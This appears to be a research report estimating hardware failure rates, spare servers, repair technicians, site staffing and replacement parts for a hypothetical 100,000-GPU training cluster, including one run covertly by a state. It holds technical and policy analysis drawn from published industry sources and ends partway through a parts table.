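The best evidence comes from Meta's tests of 15 Broadcom switches, each with the equivalent of 128 ports running at 400 gigabits per second. Broadcom (2025) announced that the switches ran for a million port-hours without a link flap in a high-temperature laboratory at Meta. Meta later extended the test to 15 million port-hours, or about 325 days for all 15 switches, and reported a mean of 2.6 million hours between failures.

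That is nearly five times the 550,000 hours for plug-in transceivers, but it is based on only about six failures (15 million divided by 2.6 million). With so few, the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 1.1 million to 6.8 million hours, and its lower end is close to Meta's best figure for plug-in transceivers. Patel and colleagues also caution that a laboratory test of 15 switches can't show how thousands would behave in a working data center. Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum* (2026) reports that Meta has since passed 50 million device-hours on a second generation. Co-packaged optics again did better in early results, but Meta's Drew Alduino said the data were still evolving.

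Co-packaged optics are harder to repair than plug-in transceivers. A technician can replace a plug-in transceiver in seconds, according to ServeTheHome's *Broadcom CPO Reliability Testing with TH5-Bailly*, but a fault in co-packaged optics may mean removing the whole switch. That would disconnect 128 ports at 400 gigabits to repair one. Manufacturers reduce the risk by putting the lasers in separate modules that technicians can replace while the switch is running. Alduino told an earlier conference that Meta had seen no failures that needed more than this kind of field repair in 15 million device-hours, according to Converge Digest. Patel and colleagues mention a rate of 0.06% for such failures, presumably an estimate, since Meta had not observed any.

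At Meta's rates, the reference cluster would have about 1,700 port failures a year at the switches, instead of 8,000, if all its switches used co-packaged optics. The 100,000 transceivers at the servers would add about 1,600 failures either way. A covert cluster built from H100s would more likely use plug-in transceivers, because co-packaged switches reached the market only in 2025, and Patel and colleagues expected large operators to adopt them slowly.

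### Replacements in the reference cluster

None of the published rates separates links that needed a new transceiver from those that only needed cleaning or reseating. The estimates below therefore depend on assumptions about which repair was needed as well as the failure rate.

| Replaced per year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transceiver modules | 500 | 2,000 | 9,600 |
| Cables | 50 | 200 | 1,400 |
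| Network cards | 20 | 360 | 1,350 |

For transceivers, the low case uses the design with the fewest fibre links, applies Alibaba's failure rate to all of them, and assumes that cleaning or reseating fixes half of the failures. The middle case assumes fibre throughout and one new module for every failed link. The high case applies Meta's rate of 1.6% to all 600,000 ports and assumes that every failure needs a new module.

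The evidence is weakest for cables. The low and middle cases allow one new cable for every ten transceivers, which is a guess. The high case takes the Llama 3 rate of switch and cable interruptions and counts each interruption as a broken cable. This overstates the number of cables that stop a job, but misses any that fail without stopping one.

The network card estimates cover all 125,000 cards in the cluster. The low case uses Meta's lowest failure rate and assumes that 7% of repairs need a new card. The middle case uses the Llama 3 rate and assumes that every network card interruption needs one. The high case uses Meta's highest rate and assumes that every failure needs one. Switches add few parts to the total, because only about 24 of the 3,900 would fail each year at Alibaba's rate, and a reboot would fix some of those.

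Transceivers and cables together need about 550 to 11,000 replacements a year, or 2 to 30 a day. The rate could exceed the high case in the first months, since Meta found that faulty cables are more common when servers are new.

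## Repair times and spare servers

A technician may take days to fix a broken server, but a training job that stops every half hour can't stay paused that long. Operators therefore swap in a spare server first and repair the broken one later. The failure rate determines how often the job stops, while the number of spare servers the cluster needs depends on how quickly technicians make repairs.

### Replacing a server within minutes

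In the ByteDance system that Wan and colleagues describe, a warm standby replaces each evicted server and the job resumes from its latest checkpoint. The evicted server is then tested and repaired without delaying the job.

Each standby has already run its self-tests and installed the job's software, and it waits at low power until the system activates it. In tests on 16,384 GPUs, using standbys made recovery up to 10.87 times as fast as cancelling the job and requesting all its machines again. ByteDance also copies each server's checkpoint to a machine outside any group that the software might evict with that server, so an eviction can't remove both copies. Google used a similar method for its first Gemini models. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google kept some hardware as hot standbys and held extra copies of the model's state in memory. Recovering from these copies raised the share of useful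 time in its largest job from 85% to 97%.

A job needs few warm standbys. ByteDance keeps enough to cover simultaneous failures 99% of the time, which means two for 128 machines and four for 1,024. These numbers imply about 1.2 failures per 1,000 machines per day, close to the eviction rate in ByteDance's three-month job. At that rate, the reference cluster would need about 25 standbys. But this assumes that another working machine soon replaces each standby that enters the job, so the operator needs more spares to cover the servers in repair.

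### The number of servers out of service

The average number of servers in repair follows from a simple rule:

servers out of service = servers removed per day × repair turnaround in days

If operators remove 10 servers a day and servers are away for an average of 5 days, 50 are out of service on average. This holds even if some repairs take an hour and others a month. The time away must include waiting for a technician, a part or a test. Repairs must also keep up with removals over the long run, or the backlog will grow without limit.

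A pool of 50 spares would be too small on almost half of all days, because the number in repair varies around its average. If servers fail independently, this number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. With an average of m servers in repair, the number of spares that covers 99% of days is roughly

m + 2.33√m

For an average of 20, the formula gives 30.4, and the exact answer is 31.

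The table applies this to the reference cluster. Earlier estimates range from 8 to 47 servers needing attention a day, and 20 is within the range implied by ByteDance's evictions. Each cell gives the average number of servers out of service, with the number of spares that covers 99% of days in parentheses.

| Repair turnaround | 8 removed a day | 20 removed a day | 47 removed a day |
|---|---|---|---|
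| 1 day | 8 (15) | 20 (31) | 47 (64) |
| 3 days | 24 (36) | 60 (79) | 141 (169) |
| 5 days | 40 (55) | 100 (124) | 235 (271) |
| 14 days | 112 (137) | 280 (320) | 658 (718) |

Even the largest pool, 718 servers, is only 5.7% of the cluster's 12,500. The estimate's main weakness is that it assumes failures are independent. ByteDance's tests include a switch failure that removes 32 machines at once, which would immediately exhaust a pool of 31. Those machines would usually return once someone fixed the switch, but the operator would need extra spares until then.

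### Measured and assumed repair times

Microsoft's *SIGMA* gives the most detailed figures. Between March and August 2025, the average time to return a faulty server to use fell from 55.5 hours to 5.0. Detection time fell from 26.8 hours to 0.6, and testing time from 28.8 hours to 4.5. Most of the improvement came from software that found faults and filed repair requests without waiting for an operator.

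These figures exclude the time needed to repair the hardware. The paper assumes that replacement hardware is available immediately, and notes that real repair times depend mainly on when outside companies can service the accelerators. The cluster ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud, which could move a user's work from a broken server to a healthy one. The 5.0 hours therefore measure how soon the user could have a working server again, while the broken one might still be waiting for a technician. The paper's overview reports a different drop, from 116.4 hours to 11.9, and doesn't explain the difference.

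The out-of-service rule gives a rough check on turnaround. About 13.7% of the cluster was unavailable in March, and the early cluster had 5.5 disruptions a day. If each server held eight accelerators and each disruption removed one server, about 29 to 37 servers were out at a time, and the average turnaround was five to seven days. This estimate is much closer to the overview's 116 hours than to 55.5 hours. It would be too high if some of the capacity was unavailable for other reasons.

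*Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) assumes that hardware repairs take three or five days and software faults take three hours to fix. It cautions that the hardware times are "perhaps on the low-side" for parts in high demand. In its simulation of about 32,000 GPUs failing at the Llama 3 rate, more than 0.1% were out of service 81% of the time. Multiplying daily failures by repair time gives a similar result. A cluster of that size would have about 12 hardware failures a day, so an average of 36 to 60 GPUs, or 0.11% to 0.18%, would be out of service.

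None of these figures measures how long a vendor takes to repair and return a part. If the operator has a replacement module in stock, the server can go back into use while the broken module is away, and a slow vendor only increases the number of modules the operator must stock. Without spares, the server would be out of use until a module arrived. For example, at 3,000 GPU replacements a year and a 30-day return time, about 250 modules would be away at any moment.

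Replacing a failed part doesn't always return a server to service. In the cluster Lablup studied, some servers couldn't rejoin after a hardware replacement because nobody had renewed their GPU licences. The training job couldn't fill its 60 places and kept failing to restart for hours. Servers that operators didn't trust often took up the three spare places, and one stayed out of the main job for at least 793 hours, or 33 days. If each of the 17 failure events in Lablup's 55-day record had removed one server, three spares would have been enough on 99% of days only if servers returned within about two and a half days on average.

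Testing also takes time, but a server that returns too early can slow down thousands of others. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes servers at Amazon that passed standard tests and then performed badly in training. When a network card failed, for example, the communication software sent its traffic through another GPU's card. The job kept running, but each step took 8.7 seconds instead of 8.4. Amazon now tests suspect servers with workloads that imitate real training before they rejoin the cluster. Failed repairs also add to the workload. If one repair in five failed, each fault would need 1.25 repairs on average.

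### What AIReSim shows about repair

*AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) simulates this whole cycle for a job on 4,096 servers. The job starts with a few warm standbys. Behind them is a working pool of idle servers reserved for the job, and then a spare pool whose servers run other work until the job needs them. A failed server first goes through automated repair, which takes two hours by default. If that isn't enough, it goes to manual repair, which takes two days. Either repair can fail unnoticed and return a faulty server to the cluster. If both pools run out, training stops until a server comes back.

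The team varied each input in turn, along with the size of the working pool. Only the time the job took to recover after a failure and the time it waited for a server from the spare pool had much effect on total training time. Changing the failure rate, the success rate of repairs, or the manual repair time (from one to three days) made little difference.

This was probably because the simulated cluster had so many spares, as the team acknowledges. The default inputs imply 26 to 36 failures a day, after allowing for the time when the job is stopped. Even if every failed server needed two days of manual repair, no more than about 75 would be out on average. The spare pool alone held 200, so a shortage was unlikely at any of the repair times tested. With only a few dozen spares in all, repair time could have mattered a great deal.

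The simulation's values are hypothetical and don't describe Meta's clusters, although two of the researchers work there. Pattabiraman and colleagues call the failure rates consistent with the Llama 3 run, but the defaults give 10 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day of running, at least 2.6 times the Llama 3 rate. The recommended number of spares is also unclear. They say 32 additional servers are enough, for a working pool of 4,160, but that pool is 64 larger than the job requires. The simulation is most useful for showing that repair time hardly affects training as long as spares are available.

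### Keeping most of a 100,000-GPU job running

Spare servers can't remove the delay of restarting the job, which Meta estimates takes up more than half of the time at 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues therefore chose to stop restarting the whole job.

The method divides the cluster into replicas that each hold a full copy of the model and train on different data. Meta's test used 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each. At the end of each step, the replicas combine their gradients using communication software that can drop or add a replica without rebuilding every connection. If a server fails, the other replicas wait up to 60 seconds, drop the replica that contains it, repeat the step if necessary and continue training.

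Meanwhile, the damaged replica gets a replacement server and restarts. It copies the model's current state directly from a healthy replica while the others train the next step. It has done no training in that step, so it contributes a gradient of zero. All the replicas then apply the same combined gradient and end the step with identical models.

By the team's calculation, each failure now stops the whole job for 3 minutes instead of 10. For the other 7 minutes of recovery, 11 of the 12 replicas keep working. With a failure every 18 minutes, the effective training time is

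(8 + 7 × 11/12)/18 = 80%,

compared with 8/18, or 44%, when everything stops. The paper prints 11/18 in place of 11/12, which would give only 68%, but its stated result of 80% is correct.

The stall measured in a test on 98,000 GPUs was longer than 3 minutes. After the team shut down one replica, the job took about three minutes to resume, and the replica's return added another 100 seconds. A software bug and a system that smooths changes in power use accounted for 90 seconds of this. The team had found fixes for both but had not yet repeated the test. With the measured stall, effective training time would be about 72%.

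The benefit also depends on the failure rate. The table shows the same calculation for the reference cluster's three interruption rates, excluding repeated work.

| Time between interruptions | Whole job stops for 10 minutes | Whole job stops for 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 80% | 93% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 88% |
| 18 minutes | 44% | 80% |

Google has used a similar approach in a full production run. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes training across several groups of 8,960 TPUs, with hardware interruptions several times an hour. When part of the system failed, the job continued without it at about 97% of normal speed. Training lost tens of seconds per interruption instead of 10 minutes or more, and the TPUs spent 93.4% of the run computing. This is stronger evidence than Meta's single short test, although Google doesn't give the total number of chips or the exact failure rate.

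Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method in which groups of chips train separately and send updates to a central system, which doesn't wait for a missing group. The team simulated a failure rate of one per chip per year, almost six times the Llama 3 rate. With 150,000 chips, the share of useful computing time was 72% if the whole job stopped at each failure, 88% if it could continue on fewer chips, and 98% with eight separate groups. With 2.4 million chips, the shares were 18%, 40% and 80%. The team's real training experiments used only thousands of chips.

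### Whether failures limit scaling

Epoch AI argues that hardware failures won't limit the size of training runs. It finds that failures would become critical at about 70 million GPUs if checkpoints were saved to storage as fast as in the Llama 3 run. Keeping checkpoints in other GPUs' memory raises this limit to about 560 million, and it is higher if the model grows with the cluster.

This seems to conflict with Meta's finding that ordinary recovery was already unacceptable at 100,000 GPUs. The main difference is that Epoch AI's formula counts checkpoints and repeated work but omits the restart. If each restart takes time r, the fraction of time lost becomes roughly

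c/t + Nλ(t/2 + r)

With a failure every 30 minutes, checkpoints and repeated work take up about 5% of the reference cluster's time, and 10-minute restarts take up another 33%. At 300,000 GPUs and the same failure rate per GPU, failures would occur every 10 minutes, as fast as the job could recover from them, so saving checkpoints faster wouldn't help. *SPARe* (2026), a paper on training with more than 100,000 GPUs, also treats downtime, rather than lost progress, as the main concern once restarts dominate.

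Epoch AI's conclusion is still reasonable for clusters that can recover one part at a time, as Google's and Meta's results show, but it is too optimistic for an operator that has to restart the whole job at every failure. A covert operator would have to develop or obtain software for partial recovery, or accept a slower run.

Epoch AI calculates that a million-GPU cluster would have 20 server failures an hour, so it would need 480 spare servers if each replacement took one day. This applies the out-of-service rule with no margin for random variation, and covering 99% of days would take about 530. By these figures, the loss would stay below 1% of the cluster for replacement times up to about 2.6 days, although Epoch AI says it would do so even if replacements took several days. Five-day replacements would require 2,400 spare servers, or 1.9% of the cluster, which is still a small loss.

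### The cost of slow repair

If the reference cluster has 20 servers removed a day, lengthening the repair turnaround from 1 day to 14 days raises the number of spares needed from 31 to 320. The extra 289 servers are about 2.3% of the cluster. As long as spares are ready when needed, the training job is interrupted no more often and recovers just as quickly. An analyst therefore can't assume that slow repairs would stop a covert cluster from training, or that technicians must be on site every day. If a crew came once a fortnight, about 280 servers would be waiting for repair when it arrived, and 320 spares would usually be enough.

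An operator that ran out of spares could also take servers from part of the training job. With replicas like Meta's, breaking up one of the 12 would free more than 1,000 servers to replace those removed from the others, but would reduce the cluster's training speed by about 8%. Without any repairs, the freed servers would last about 50 days at 20 removals a day and 22 days at 47. They might last longer in practice, because many removed servers need only a reboot or a test.

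Slow repair wastes more computing capacity in rack-scale systems, where one broken GPU can idle a whole group. Arfeen and colleagues calculate that a job on about 32,000 GPUs would need roughly 2,500 spare GPUs, or 7.6%, if it could use only complete groups of 64. Their alternative lets a damaged group continue with its remaining GPUs and a smaller share of the work. In simulations of this method, training slowed by no more than about 3%, even when many GPUs had failed.

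Waiting longer between visits does not reduce the number of repairs. At 20 removals a day, a crew has 280 servers to deal with each fortnight, whether it works every day or comes once.

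## How many technicians a cluster needs

Repairing 280 broken servers a fortnight could require a dozen technicians or three dozen, depending on how long each repair takes. An analyst can estimate crew size by adding up the hours of repair work, or by scaling the headcount at real data centers to the cluster's power. The two methods use different evidence, so each provides a check on the other.

The first method divides the work by the time each person has for it:

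technicians = repairs per day × hours per repair / productive hours per technician per day

### How long a repair takes

Operators seldom publish how long technicians spend working on a repair. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, write that most physical repairs in data centers take days and that technicians finish urgent ones in hours, but these times include waiting for a technician. Patel and Nishball's estimate of several hours at best for a GPU server is closer to the working time.

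*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) estimates that a robot in space would take 45 to 102 minutes to replace a computing, storage or network cartridge. The robot would need 6 to 15 minutes to confirm the fault and make the equipment safe, 3 to 9 to reach the part, 9 to 18 to remove it, 12 to 24 to install the new one, and 15 to 36 to test it. These are planning values for parts designed for easy removal, and they exclude repeated attempts. A technician on Earth must also find the fault, fetch the part from the store and run longer tests, so two hours per server is a reasonable low assumption. The estimates below use four hours in the middle case and six in the high case.

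A faulty network link may need several visits. According to Hong and colleagues at Microsoft, the first repair request for a link there usually leads to reseating, in which a technician pulls out the transceiver, waits a few seconds and pushes it back in. If the link fails again, a technician cleans the transceiver and the end of the fibre. Some cables contain eight or more fibres, and each needs its own inspection. The technician next replaces the transceivers and eventually the cable, which usually means laying new fibre beside and above the racks. If the link still fails, the technician replaces the network card or the switch. If each visit takes an hour, a link that needs reseating, cleaning and replacement takes three hours of work.

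### From repairs to technicians

A technician on a 40-hour week has 2,080 paid hours a year. If leave, sickness and training take 15% of them and repairs fill 70% of the rest, the technician spends about 1,240 hours a year on repairs, or 3.4 per calendar day. The other 30% of working time covers handovers, record keeping and stock control, with some slack for days when several servers fail at once.

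The table applies these assumptions to the reference cluster. The server figures are the earlier estimates of 8, 20 and 47 servers needing attention each day. The link figures come from the three transceiver estimates and make no allowance for failures that cleaning or reseating would fix.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers needing attention per day | 8 | 20 | 47 |
| Hours per server | 2 | 4 | 6 |
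| Failed links per day | 2.5 | 5.6 | 26 |
| Hours per failed link | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Total hours of work per day | 18.5 | 97 | 360 |
| Technicians, rounded up | 6 | 29 | 106 |

The middle case is consistent with the earlier estimate of GPU replacements. At 3,000 replacements a year, technicians would install about eight GPUs a day, so roughly four in ten of the servers they handled would get a new one. The others would need a different part, a reseated module or only a test. If most of these needed only a test, an average of four hours per server would be too high.

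In the low case, crew size depends on the need for round-the-clock cover, not the amount of work. Keeping one technician on duty at all times takes 168/40 = 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, or about five after allowing for leave and sickness. Keeping two on duty therefore takes a crew of ten, although six could do the work. An operator with enough spare servers doesn't need round-the-clock cover, because broken servers can wait until morning.

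The middle case has about 430 servers per technician. According to Data Center Knowledge's *How to Get a Data Center Job at Facebook* (2017), Facebook then had one technician for every 25,000 systems at most of its sites and one for up to 40,000 at some. At that ratio, the reference cluster would need half of one technician's time.

The two ratios are compatible if Facebook's ordinary servers rarely needed a visit. If each repair took an hour, a technician with 1,240 productive hours a year could repair 5% of 25,000 servers annually. The reference cluster's middle case has 58 repairs per 100 servers each year, and each takes four hours. GPU servers would need about 12 times as many repairs per machine, and each repair would take four times as long. The hour per repair at Facebook is an assumption, but even large changes to it would not make 25,000 servers per technician realistic for a GPU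 cluster.

### The other people on site

Technicians are only part of a data center's workforce. Virginia's legislative audit commission, JLARC, lists facility managers, engineers, data technicians and maintenance staff among the direct employees. Electricians, pipefitters and security guards also work at the site full time, but usually for contractors. *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* (Pitcock, 2026) adds logistics staff, who receive shipments and order parts. Pitcock is a senior vice president at Oracle, which operates AI data centers for OpenAI.

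*How to Land a Six-Figure Data Center Job* (Rumage, 2026) distinguishes technicians, who install and troubleshoot computing equipment, from critical facilities engineers. The engineers maintain the chillers, generators, backup batteries and switchgear. They need to respond at any hour because a cooling or power failure can stop the whole cluster, and spare servers can't make up for that.

The table combines the technician estimates with assumed numbers for the other roles. Each round-the-clock post counts as five people. The low case has two such posts for power and cooling and two for security. The middle case has three for power and cooling and four for security, plus ten facilities engineers on weekday maintenance. The high case has six of each post, plus 20 engineers.

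| Role | Grows mainly with | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server technicians | Servers and their failure rate | 8 | 24 | 83 |
| Network and fibre technicians | Optical links | 2 | 5 | 23 |
| Electrical and cooling engineers | Megawatts | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| Security guards | Mostly fixed | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Vendor engineers | Servers and how new they are | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Managers and stores staff | Mostly fixed | 5 | 10 | 20 |
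| Total | | 35 | 89 | 221 |

Doubling the number of GPUs would roughly double the figures in the first two rows, and would more than double the second if the larger network needed another layer of switches. Switching to newer chips with the same total power would leave the electrical and cooling staff about the same and could reduce the number of servers. The number of security staff depends more on the number of entrances and the length of the fence than on what the building contains.

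Some of the people who keep a cluster running never visit it. Revelio Labs' *Not All Data Centers Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that engineers make up almost 60% of the workforce at large cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, and that these workforces can operate remotely or from headquarters. In a GPU cluster, remote operators watch for failures, restart jobs and decide which servers to remove. Keeping one operator on duty at all hours again takes about five people, and maintaining the software might take another 10 to 20 engineers. The table excludes these remote staff, but a covert cluster with no outside network connection would need them on site.

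### Jobs per megawatt at real sites

Public employment figures mix headcounts with forecasts and contractual minimums. Microsoft (2026) provides a rare headcount for a large AI site, reporting nearly 550 full-time employees in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in June 2026, when its first data center there was fully operational. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimates the site's IT power at 369 MW, which gives about 1.5 workers per megawatt.

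It's unclear whom Microsoft counted. A month earlier, a company spokesperson said it had hired about 375 people for full-time positions in Wisconsin, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Microsoft Says 375 Workers Hired for Mount Pleasant Data Center* (2026). Microsoft may have hired quickly as the site opened, or the later figure may include contractors. Microsoft (2025) had forecast a total of about 500 employees and contractors by the end of 2026. The count of 375 works out to about one worker per megawatt.

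Data center representatives told JLARC that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. JLARC also estimated that data centers across Virginia accounted for more than 8,000 full-time jobs, including contractors, in the 2023 fiscal year. Those data centers used 5,050 MW of power in total, so they had about 1.6 jobs per megawatt.

The rule of 50 workers per building seems somewhat high compared with the statewide total. Virginia had over 63 million square feet of data centers, which would mean at least 12,600 workers at one per 5,000 square feet. Some of the difference may arise because the floor area is from a later date than the job estimate, and new buildings may not have had their full staff. Food and Water Watch, a campaign group, extrapolated from Virginia to estimate that the United States had as few as 23,000 permanent data center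 workers in 2024. Its figures imply about 1.5 jobs per megawatt, close to the ratio from JLARC's estimate.

Stargate is OpenAI's programme of very large data centers. The forecasts for its first site, in Abilene, Texas, differ by a factor of 30.

- The site's operators guaranteed at least 57 jobs, and the local development corporation expected 100 from the first phase, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025).
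- Construction Owners reports an expected 300 permanent jobs.
- Oracle (2025) promised nearly 1,700 on-site jobs at the campus and a nearby expansion.

These figures measure different things. A guarantee is a number the developer is confident of exceeding, while Oracle's total includes a second area. Pitcock later wrote that Oracle's AI sites typically employ more than a thousand people each as they grow, and forecast nearly 8,000 hires across four states, but like the earlier figures, these are not counts of people at work.

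Forecasts can also change quickly. Albuquerque Journal's *Oracle doubles Project Jupiter job projections* reports that the estimate for a Stargate site in New Mexico rose from 750 permanent jobs to 1,500. Oracle attributed the increase to the scale of resources AI data centers need. The site may also have grown, since permit applications showed far more power generation than the developers had disclosed when county commissioners approved the project. Oracle (2026) still expects about 1,500 jobs, nearly double the 775 its agreements with the county require, and plans to start long-term hiring in 2027.

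The table scales the main figures to the reference cluster. It uses 150 MW for figures based on IT power. JLARC's figure covers the power of the whole facility, so the table applies it to the cluster's total demand of 180 to 210 MW. Rumage doesn't specify which kind of power the figures for Google's site and the Wisconsin Stargate site refer to, so those rows use the full range.

| Site | Kind of figure | Jobs | MW | Jobs per MW | Reference cluster |
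|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, all data centers | Estimate of actual jobs | 8,000 | 5,050 | 1.6 | 290–330 |
| Microsoft, Wisconsin, June 2026 | Count | 550 | 369 | 1.5 | 220 |
| Microsoft, Wisconsin, May 2026 | Count of people hired | 375 | 369 | 1.0 | 150 |
| Stargate, Wisconsin | Forecast | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 150–210 |
| Stargate, New Mexico | Forecast | 1,500 | 1,750 | 0.86 | 130 |
| Stargate, New Mexico | Contractual minimum | 775 | 1,750 | 0.44 | 66 |
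| Google, Kansas City | Forecast | 200 | 500 | 0.40 | 60–84 |
| Stargate, Abilene | Forecast | 300 | 824 | 0.36 | 55 |

Small data centers need far more people per megawatt than very large ones. By Rumage's figures, an average facility that uses 2 to 5 MW might employ 30 permanent workers, or 6 to 15 per megawatt. Even a small site needs managers, guards and someone on call at night, while a very large site spreads these people over more megawatts.

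Microsoft expects about 800 employees once its second Wisconsin building is fully operational. Epoch AI projects 2,263 MW of IT power at the site in 2028, which would mean only 0.35 workers per megawatt. That ratio may be too low, because the power projection may include a further expansion to the north that Microsoft expects to add hundreds more jobs. Microsoft has forecast 2,000 jobs for the completed development. If that forecast covers the same buildings as the power projection, the ratio is 0.88, almost the same as in Oracle's forecast for New Mexico.

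Revelio Labs forecasts that more than 700 data centers under construction in the United States could create 700,000 to 2.5 million on-premises jobs, which is too high to use. That is 1,000 to 3,600 jobs per data center, while the typical building JLARC describes has 50 workers and Microsoft's very large one has 550. Revelio Labs probably included employees who work elsewhere when it calculated each company's employees per square foot.

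### Comparing the two estimates

The repair-based method gives 89 people in the middle case, with a range of 35 to 221. Scaling from the headcounts and JLARC's estimate gives 150 to 330, and the forecasts mostly fall between 55 and 210. The methods agree to within a factor of about two or three, and the evidence isn't good enough to support a more precise estimate.

Real sites probably have more people than the repair-based method predicts because the method includes only the jobs an analyst thinks to list. Real sites also have trainees, safety staff, people who install upgrades and people hired before the next building opens. Virginia's average is also high because it includes many small sites, and some that rent space to tenants with their own technicians.

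Floor area gives another rough estimate. Under JLARC's rule of one worker per 5,000 square feet, Abilene, which will have up to 4 million square feet, would have about 800 workers, well within the range of forecasts. At Abilene's power per square foot, the reference cluster would occupy about 730,000 square feet and have about 150 workers.

For the reference cluster run by an ordinary commercial operator, a reasonable central estimate is therefore a permanent staff of about 150, with a plausible range of 80 to 300. About 30 of the 150 would repair servers and network links, with a range of 10 to 100. Indeed Hiring Lab finds that about a quarter of US data center job openings are for installation and maintenance workers. Applying that share to Microsoft's 550 and scaling by power gives 56 people. The category may include cooling mechanics as well as server technicians, so 56 is compatible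 with a repair crew of 30.

A covert operator could go below this range if it accepted slow repairs, hired no trainees and had no expansion to prepare for. The low case of 35 people is a better guide to that minimum than any commercial headcount. However, it requires the cluster to have settled into a low failure rate, which is unlikely for a new one.

### New clusters, liquid cooling and automated diagnosis

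A cluster needs the most technicians in its first months. At the rate in RSC-1's worst 30-day period, the reference cluster would have 219 interruptions a day. If the same share of interruptions needed a technician as in the middle case, technicians would have to attend to 93 servers a day, which would take 110 server technicians instead of 24. Assuming the same share is pessimistic, because software caused many of RSC-1's failures.

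With only the usual 24 technicians, the backlog would grow by about 73 servers a day and use up a pool of 320 spare servers in less than five days. The operator would have to bring in more technicians or run a smaller job until the failures declined.

Installation also takes many hours. When the transceiver and cable are separate parts, technicians clean both before connecting them, according to Hong and colleagues. If connecting and testing each link took 15 minutes, the 300,000 fibre links in the reference cluster's full-capacity design would take 75,000 hours, or about six months of work for 120 people. Many of them could stay to handle the early failures and then leave, so a first-year headcount would overstate the permanent crew.

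Liquid cooling probably increases the work, though by an uncertain amount. The study of orbital data centers allows 4 to 10.5 hours to replace a pump, valve or manifold, compared with less than two for a computing cartridge. A technician may also have to disconnect coolant lines before removing a server and check for leaks afterwards. If this added an hour to each of the 20 repairs a day in the middle case, the cluster would need six more technicians. It would also need people to maintain the pumps and the coolant.

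Automated diagnosis reduces the number of technicians a cluster needs, though published success rates can exaggerate the reduction. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) reports that during one month in 2018, Facebook's repair software dealt with 99.7% of the faults in the switches that connect racks of servers and 75% of those in the core devices that connect data centers. However, in about 8.5% of automated repairs, the software collected details of a broken fan or an unresponsive device and then gave the job to a technician.

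Most faults that software can fix need no new part. The reference cluster's repair figures already leave out many of those faults, so an analyst shouldn't reduce the figures by 99%. Better diagnosis saves time spent finding the fault. If it cut the average server repair from four hours to three, the middle case would need 18 server technicians instead of 24.

### Repair robots in 2025 and 2026

Hong and colleagues divide data center automation into five levels, from level 0, where technicians do everything by hand, to level 4, where machines make every repair without supervision. Their own prototypes are between levels 2 and 3. One robot moves cables aside and reseats a transceiver. Another separates the transceiver from the fibre, then inspects and cleans both. It inspects eight fibres in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person, and the whole operation takes a few minutes. When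 the robot can't confirm that a part is clean, it requests human help. The team has not tried to make it lay new fibre.

More recent work at Microsoft uses two robot arms, one to clear cables away from a port and the other to insert the transceiver. The arms have done this in physical experiments as well as in simulation. Neither project shows how much labour a robot would save in a working data center.

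Meta is testing robots for maintenance work at its own sites. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED, describes two dual-armed robots that have been learning to swap network cables in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. They are slower than technicians and work under supervision. Meta is also testing a robotic arm that switches servers off and on, and machines in Ohio that reseat components. Robots that move racks and track inventory already operate at several sites, but the inventory robots struggle with corners and loose cables, and their greyscale cameras can't distinguish green indicator lights from red ones.

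One Meta worker told WIRED that a successful cable-swapping robot could eliminate up to 80% of the work in some roles, but the technology doesn't work well enough yet. Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots can't handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, so the newest clusters would benefit least. The head of another robotics company said the field had many pilots and "no provable working solution".

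The best assumption for a cluster operating in late 2026 is that robots replace no technicians. Most of the repair work is on the servers, so even if robots did all the reseating and cleaning of network links, they would save only about 11 hours of work a day in the middle case, equal to three of the 29 technicians.

### The people who build the site

Construction requires far more people than operation. Nearly 10,000 workers helped build Microsoft's first Wisconsin facility over two years, and Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin* reports a daily peak of more than 3,000. Microsoft expected its new data centers in the area to require about 12.1 million hours of labor to build, which would take a permanent staff of 800 more than seven years.

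More than 6,400 construction workers were on site at Abilene every day in September 2025, and more than 8,000 had worked on the project by March 2026. Oracle forecasts about 4,000 construction jobs at each of its New Mexico and Wisconsin campuses, 5,000 at another Texas site and up to 3,000 in Michigan. Google forecasts 1,000 construction jobs in Kansas City, five times the site's permanent staff.

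Statewide figures also show far more construction jobs than permanent ones. Classet, in a company blog post, quotes a Georgia state audit that counted 28,350 data center construction jobs in 2025 and 5,471 permanent ones. In Virginia, JLARC's consultants estimated that data center construction directly supported about 28,000 workers a year, while the data centers directly employed 4,400 people to operate them. The 4,400 excludes contractors, so the true ratio of construction workers to operating staff is smaller.

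Industry representatives told JLARC that about 1,500 workers are on site at the height of construction and that a building usually takes 12 to 18 months. Scaling Microsoft's daily peak by IT power gives about 1,200 workers for the reference cluster. A state that built such a cluster from nothing would therefore need roughly eight to ten times as many people at the peak of construction as it would later need to run the cluster. A state that installed the servers in an existing building with enough power and cooling could avoid much of the construction work but would still need the installation crew.

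## How many replacement parts a covert cluster would use

After the installation crew leaves, the reference cluster would use about 9,600 replacement parts a year in the middle case, including 3,000 GPU modules. Packed on pallets, a year's parts would fill about one and a half large trucks. The operator could receive them month by month, buy several years' supply along with the original hardware, or replace nothing and let the cluster shrink.

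### Parts used per year

The table combines the earlier replacement estimates for GPUs, server memory, transceivers, cables and network cards with rougher figures for drives, power supplies and cooling parts.

| Replaced per year | Low | Middle | High | Middle, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU modules | 1,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 250 |
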